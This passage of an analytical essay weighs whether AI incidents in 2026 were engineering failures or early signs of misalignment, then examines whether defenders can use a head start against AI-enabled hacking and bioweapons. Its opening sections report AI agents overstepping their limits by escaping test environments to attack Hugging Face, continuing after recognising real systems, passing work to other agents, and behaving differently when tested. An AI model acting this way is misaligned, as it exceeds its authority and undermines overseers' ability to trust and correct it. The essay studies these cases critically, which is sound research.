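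However, an AGI could end the interval without lasting hostility. If it seriously harmed people because that was the easiest way to finish its work, its victims would be no better off than if it had been hostile. The harm would probably be easier to stop, because such an AGI would have no reason to continue once it had finished or failed. But in the Hugging Face attack, agents passed unfinished work on to others, so projects could outlast the agents that began them.

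### Early warnings or engineering failures

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, with the main fault in the test set-up rather than the models' aims. If so, developers mostly need to check their network connections, set solvable tasks, state clearly what is off limits, and watch the tests as they run. OpenAI's case partly supports this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

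The other reading is that the models' tendency to overstep is the real problem and will become more dangerous as the models become more capable. AISI says its incident shows a "direction of travel". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and traced the behaviour back to more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

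The engineering reading explains well how the agents reached real systems, but not why some continued after recognising where they were. Anthropic is encouraged that its newest model stopped, but acknowledges that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The early-warning reading fits the agents' persistence better, but it also assumes that cheating on a task can lead to wanting power beyond it, and these cases provide no direct evidence of that.

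Researchers could test the two readings by repeating the incidents with one thing changed at a time. If agents stopped overstepping when the task was solvable and the prompt stated the limits, better engineering might be enough. If they knowingly broke clear rules even then, or went on gathering access after they had finished, that would suggest a deeper problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that a bad action alone doesn't prove misalignment, because the model may have had a harmless reason. It suggests checking whether the model gets round a simple fix, such as a basic filter, as a model that intended to subvert its limits would.

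The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Researchers could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it came from a few badly scored tasks, developers could correct those. If it persisted after that, the first AGI would probably have it too.

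Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found none. Even if the search was perfect and the runs were independent, this would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about 1 in 900. A developer that ran such a model a million times could still see over 1,000 cases. AISI also found that a few models behaved differently when they recognised a test, so researchers would need records of ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

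## Whether defenders can turn time into protection

A head start helps only if defenders use it to build protection that works, whether the first malicious AGI obeys a criminal or pursues its own aims. The months after April 2026 are the best test so far. For almost five months before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, a selected group of defenders had access to Claude Mythos, which was much better at hacking than any model attackers could download.

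### When more effort helps the attacker

Better AI lets both sides search harder for weaknesses. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied who gains from this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), using simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software. In both models, when the two sides invest more, attackers benefit at first, but defenders benefit once investment is high enough. A small army can't cover a long border, so a small invading force can find a gap. If both armies keep growing, the defenders eventually have enough soldiers to close every gap.

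A simplified calculation gives the same pattern for software. Suppose that a program has *n* flaws, that each side finds a share *f* of them, and that the two searches are independent. If defenders repair a share *r* of the flaws they find, the number that attackers know about and can still use is

*n* × *f* × (1 − *r* × *f*)

The table gives this number for a program with 100 flaws.

| Share each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair 80% | Defenders repair half |
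|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 20.6 | 50.0 |

If defenders repair everything they find, attackers do best when each side finds half the flaws, and after that more searching helps defenders. More generally, if each side finds a share *f* of the flaws and defenders repair a share *r* of what they find, the number of usable flaws starts to fall once *f* exceeds 1 ÷ (2*r*). Since *f* can't exceed 1, the number of usable flaws never falls if defenders repair half or less of what they find, so better search tools keep helping attackers even if defenders have the same tools.

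The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because if both sides use similar models they will often find the same flaws, and defenders will repair more of the ones attackers know about. But a single usable flaw may be enough for an attack. Even if each side finds 99% of the flaws and defenders repair all the ones they find, attackers have a 63% chance of knowing at least one that defenders missed.

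### Why a friendly AGI might not be enough

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects that good AGIs would fail to protect people from bad ones in many scenarios. Attacking may be easier than defending, as it is for someone who releases a pathogen. People may also not trust a friendly AGI enough to let it defend them. To protect a company's network, it might need to change software and shut down machines, and an owner who wasn't sure of its aims would take a big risk by letting it. Finally, defenders have to obey the law, ask permission and pay for their computers, whereas a hostile AGI could steal what it needed.

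Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees the remaining options as drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct. His worry about trust seems strongest where a defence has to act immediately. An AI that proposes a repair to a program needs no special powers, because people can test the repair before installing it, but testing takes time.

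History gives some reason to think Byrnes is too pessimistic. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, so criminals have far more computing power than they did then, yet they haven't made the internet unusable. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people who die in wars shows almost no long-term trend between 1400 and 2013, despite the invention of tanks and aircraft. One possible explanation is that attackers have to defend themselves too. An invading army must hold the land it takes, and hackers need secure computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes attackers more vulnerable.

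However, a stable average can hide large swings. The death rate in wars has varied about a hundredfold, and a swing of that size in deaths from pandemics would be a catastrophe even if the rate later returned to normal. The death rate is also a poor measure of whether technology favours attack. Defenders had the advantage in the First World War, which still killed millions, perhaps because the death rate depends more on how many deaths a country will accept before it gives up. The low losses on the internet partly reflect what people chose to expose, since they moved their money online only because encryption made it reasonably safe. The explanation that attackers need defences doesn't apply to a terrorist who expects to die, or to an AGI that has no population to protect.

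### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos, is a small-scale test of these arguments. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. By July, the American cybersecurity agency CISA was also using Mythos to scan government systems, according to SC Media.

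Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that the partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

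Mozilla and Cloudflare own their code and pay people to repair it, but much other software depends on open-source projects run largely by volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 of these projects. Checkers, nearly all from outside security firms, then assessed 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

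The share of flaws that had been fixed doubled between May and November but was still low. The table counts flaws of every severity. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws it finds in open-source software.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
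| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported over six times as many flaws as maintainers fixed. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 that remained open, even if no more reports arrived. More reports will certainly arrive, because Claude models had produced 37,966 possible findings and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

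These counts are uncertain. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss some fixes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also reports that the company lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the project's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). An earlier VulnCheck analysis found a similar mismatch, with 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger.

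False alarms also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had examined 34 of them and concluded that 19 weren't security flaws and six were real but minor.

Even on Anthropic's higher count, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the reported flaws. In the formula above, *r* would be 0.12, far below the 0.5 at which more searching can start to help defenders. This figure is a little unfair to maintainers because many reports were recent, and *r* will rise as they work through them. It also leaves out companies that repair their own code. Anthropic says business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by 2 November.

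Anthropic doesn't know how many of the 629 fixes reached users, because its count ends when the maintainers release a fix. Users can take a long time to install it. TechCentral.ie's *IBM’s AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse finds hundreds of Java flaws* cites a finding that programs written in Java, a language common in business software, used outside components that were a median of almost 500 days behind the latest major version.

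### Attacks on Firefox between a fix and its installation

Publishing a fix can put users at risk until they install it, because attackers can study the change to learn what was wrong. This once took rare expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos produced working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Microsoft Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish that code.

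In July, the co-founder of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open model was close to Mythos at producing working attacks. That autumn, Epoch AI tested whether the open model GLM-5.3 could produce them, giving it a browser version and the code changes that the developers had published since. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the model produced a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. Merely visiting a malicious web page could have let an attacker steal files from a person's computer.

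Installing published fixes sooner would have helped, but each attack also needed a flaw that nobody had made public, which GLM-5.3 found on its own every time. Mozilla fixed the flaw in the Firefox version released on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. Mozilla had been using Mythos to help repair Firefox since the spring, so even a well-equipped defender with a head start had missed a flaw that a cheaper, downloadable model could find.

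GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, even though Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on the attempt, roughly a hundred times the cost of one successful attack on Firefox. This is good evidence that defenders can make attacks much more expensive, but Epoch AI warns that better models might succeed. People may also get further by guiding the model. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

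The experiment took place in a controlled setting, and Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* (2026) cautions that not just anyone could repeat it. A criminal would also have to lure people to the page and avoid detection. But if a new version comes out every week and he needs two days to prepare an attack on the current one, he has five days to use it before the next fix, and longer against people who update late.

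### The disclosures of Black October

In October 2026, so many serious flaws became public within a few days that security specialists began to talk about "Black October". The most alarming was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind around 70% of websites. An attacker could use them to take control of a web server remotely.

According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), researchers at the company Calif discovered these flaws and built a working attack in early August, using OpenAI's models and their own expertise. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools. People had suspected some of the underlying problems for years but thought them too complex to exploit. Three groups found the same flaws, which fits the hope that attackers' and defenders' searches will overlap.

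Defenders had known about PHP2Shell for roughly 11 weeks when the PHP project released a fix on 21 October, but they lost some of this advantage at the end. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that details leaked before the fix was ready, and that volunteers did much of the work on it. Amazon saw somebody try the attack on 17 October, four days before the fix. Once the flaws were public, Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts in 45 minutes and eventually millions. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution.

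*PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026), by the security company Hacktron, reviews the main incidents and describes which ones led to attacks. The table summarises its findings as of early November.

| Incident | Fixed or blocked | Known attacks | Evidence that attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | Widespread attempts; attackers took over 24 firewalls | Signs of AI-assisted tools, but no proof that AI wrote the attack |
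| Brotli, a data compression tool | 21 October | CISA reported attacks; one recorded attempt failed in all 50 laboratory repeats | None reported |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency | None reported |
| GitLab, a site for developing software | 21 October | None reported for the newest flaw; attempts against an older one | None reported |
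| Security keys from the company eMudhra | 17 October | None reported | None reported |

The number of attempts is a misleading measure of the harm, because an attack on PHP2Shell that works on one server rarely works on the next without changes. Wiz had not seen a completely successful attack on the systems it monitors. Hacktron found that leading closed models could adapt the attack to a new server in hours, but the open models it tested could not. This makes it less likely that open models were responsible for most of the October attacks, although a skilled person could have adapted the attack where an open model couldn't.

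Some defenders responded quickly. Google's Chrome blocked the weak eMudhra keys within two hours of the report, and Cloudflare began protecting its customers against PHP2Shell nine hours before the public announcement. GitLab repaired the copies it runs for customers before it disclosed its flaw. All three companies could protect many people at once without waiting for each of them to act. But Byrnes thinks people may be unwilling to give a defending AGI this kind of power.

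Elsewhere, protection depended on thousands of separate decisions. The number of internet-facing machines vulnerable to PHP2Shell fell by about 67% within a week, but nearly half of the organisations originally affected still had at least one. Some had no easy solution. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that versions 8.1 and older received no official release. The volunteers behind Alpine Linux, an operating system, installed the wrong version of GitLab before attackers targeted them. The next version they installed didn't protect them either, because they were using an unrepaired copy of a component. Plex had released its fix more than two months before the attacks began, but many owners of home servers hadn't installed it.

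### What followed the release of GLM-5.3

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, there would have been more attacks and society would have been worse off, but the world would have been more or less fine. He expected existing trends to accelerate, without a step change. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and he saw little sign that much had changed. He was arguing against people such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be a disaster if criminals got hold of Mythos.

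After the October disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this but was less sure that "fine" was the right word. He described an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He had seen technology companies having to work much harder, but he had not seen public infrastructure fail. A suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance came to light that week, but Lambert considered such exchanges a poor guide because hackers have robbed them for years.

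The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release support Lambert's view that a strong open model doesn't cause immediate chaos. They are weaker evidence about what such a model would have done in April, because by late August the companies behind the most important software had spent almost five months repairing it with Mythos. Without those repairs, GLM-5.3 might have done more damage. If so, the delay partly explains the calm, though Lambert thinks it mattered less than people feared. A month is also a short time to judge by, since criminals began to exploit the Plex flaws only after a researcher had described them in public.

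There is some direct evidence of attackers using openly available AI. Axios reports that in August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This happened before Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. But a researcher who followed these forums said that many AI-made attacks weren't very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

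Dream also investigated the attack on the 24 firewalls. It was serious because two of them belonged to an organisation connected with the US government, but the use of AI is only suspected. Hacktron's review doesn't link GLM-5.3 to any of the October attacks. This is only weak evidence that attackers didn't use it, because a model run on a private machine leaves no record with a provider, and investigators may find an attacker's tools without learning which model helped to write them.

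A better test of Lambert's prediction would compare losses, successful break-ins and interruptions to essential services over many months with the earlier trend. The number of newly reported flaws is a poor substitute because, as Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out, it can grow without a matching rise in successful attacks. Defenders report the flaws they find, so the number would grow even if the world were becoming safer.

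The number of flaws should eventually fall if developers fix old ones faster than they add new ones. Developers could also prove mathematically that certain flaws are absent, a method called formal verification. In October, Anthropic said it had used this method on over 100 open-source libraries and found errors that trillions of test runs had missed. A proof covers only the properties that somebody specified, but for those properties it protects against stronger models too.

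### Why biological defence takes longer

A software patch removes a flaw for every user who installs it, but biology has no equivalent. Discovering that a pathogen would be dangerous does not make anyone immune to it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the stage at which more investment favours defenders may come much later in biology than in software, or not at all.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows how long even a fast response can take. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. British and American regulators authorised their first vaccines that December. Most of the 11 months went on trials and production, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only days. Distribution took longer still, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

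Defenders had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. If a dangerous biological ability spread as quickly, a vaccine developed as fast as the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 would come about six months too late, even if work started on the first day. Work might have to start later, because defenders can't develop a specific vaccine until they know which pathogen a terrorist would choose, and they might know only that a model could help to make one.

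Vaccine developers and several governments have set a goal of producing a new vaccine within 100 days. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the disease spreads. Suppose 100 people have it and the number of cases doubles every three days. If nothing slowed the spread, cases would pass 100 million after 20 doublings, or 60 days. If masks, cleaner air and less contact stretched the doubling time to 12 days, reaching 100 million would take 240 days, and a vaccine that took 100 days would arrive when there were only about 30,000 cases.

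Protective equipment can therefore be more useful than a faster vaccine at the start of an outbreak, and it works against many airborne pathogens. But even with AI, a stockpile still takes years of spending on equipment that may never be needed, masks still deteriorate in storage, and factories still can't suddenly make enough for everybody.

Screening DNA orders is biology's closest equivalent to a software update, since companies can add a newly dangerous sequence to their lists in a day. Getting every supplier to screen takes longer. If nine out of ten do, a determined buyer can go to the tenth, and one country's law doesn't bind suppliers elsewhere. A software company can at least begin repairs when somebody reports a flaw, but governments would have to agree on screening rules and buy protective equipment before a model with the dangerous ability became public.
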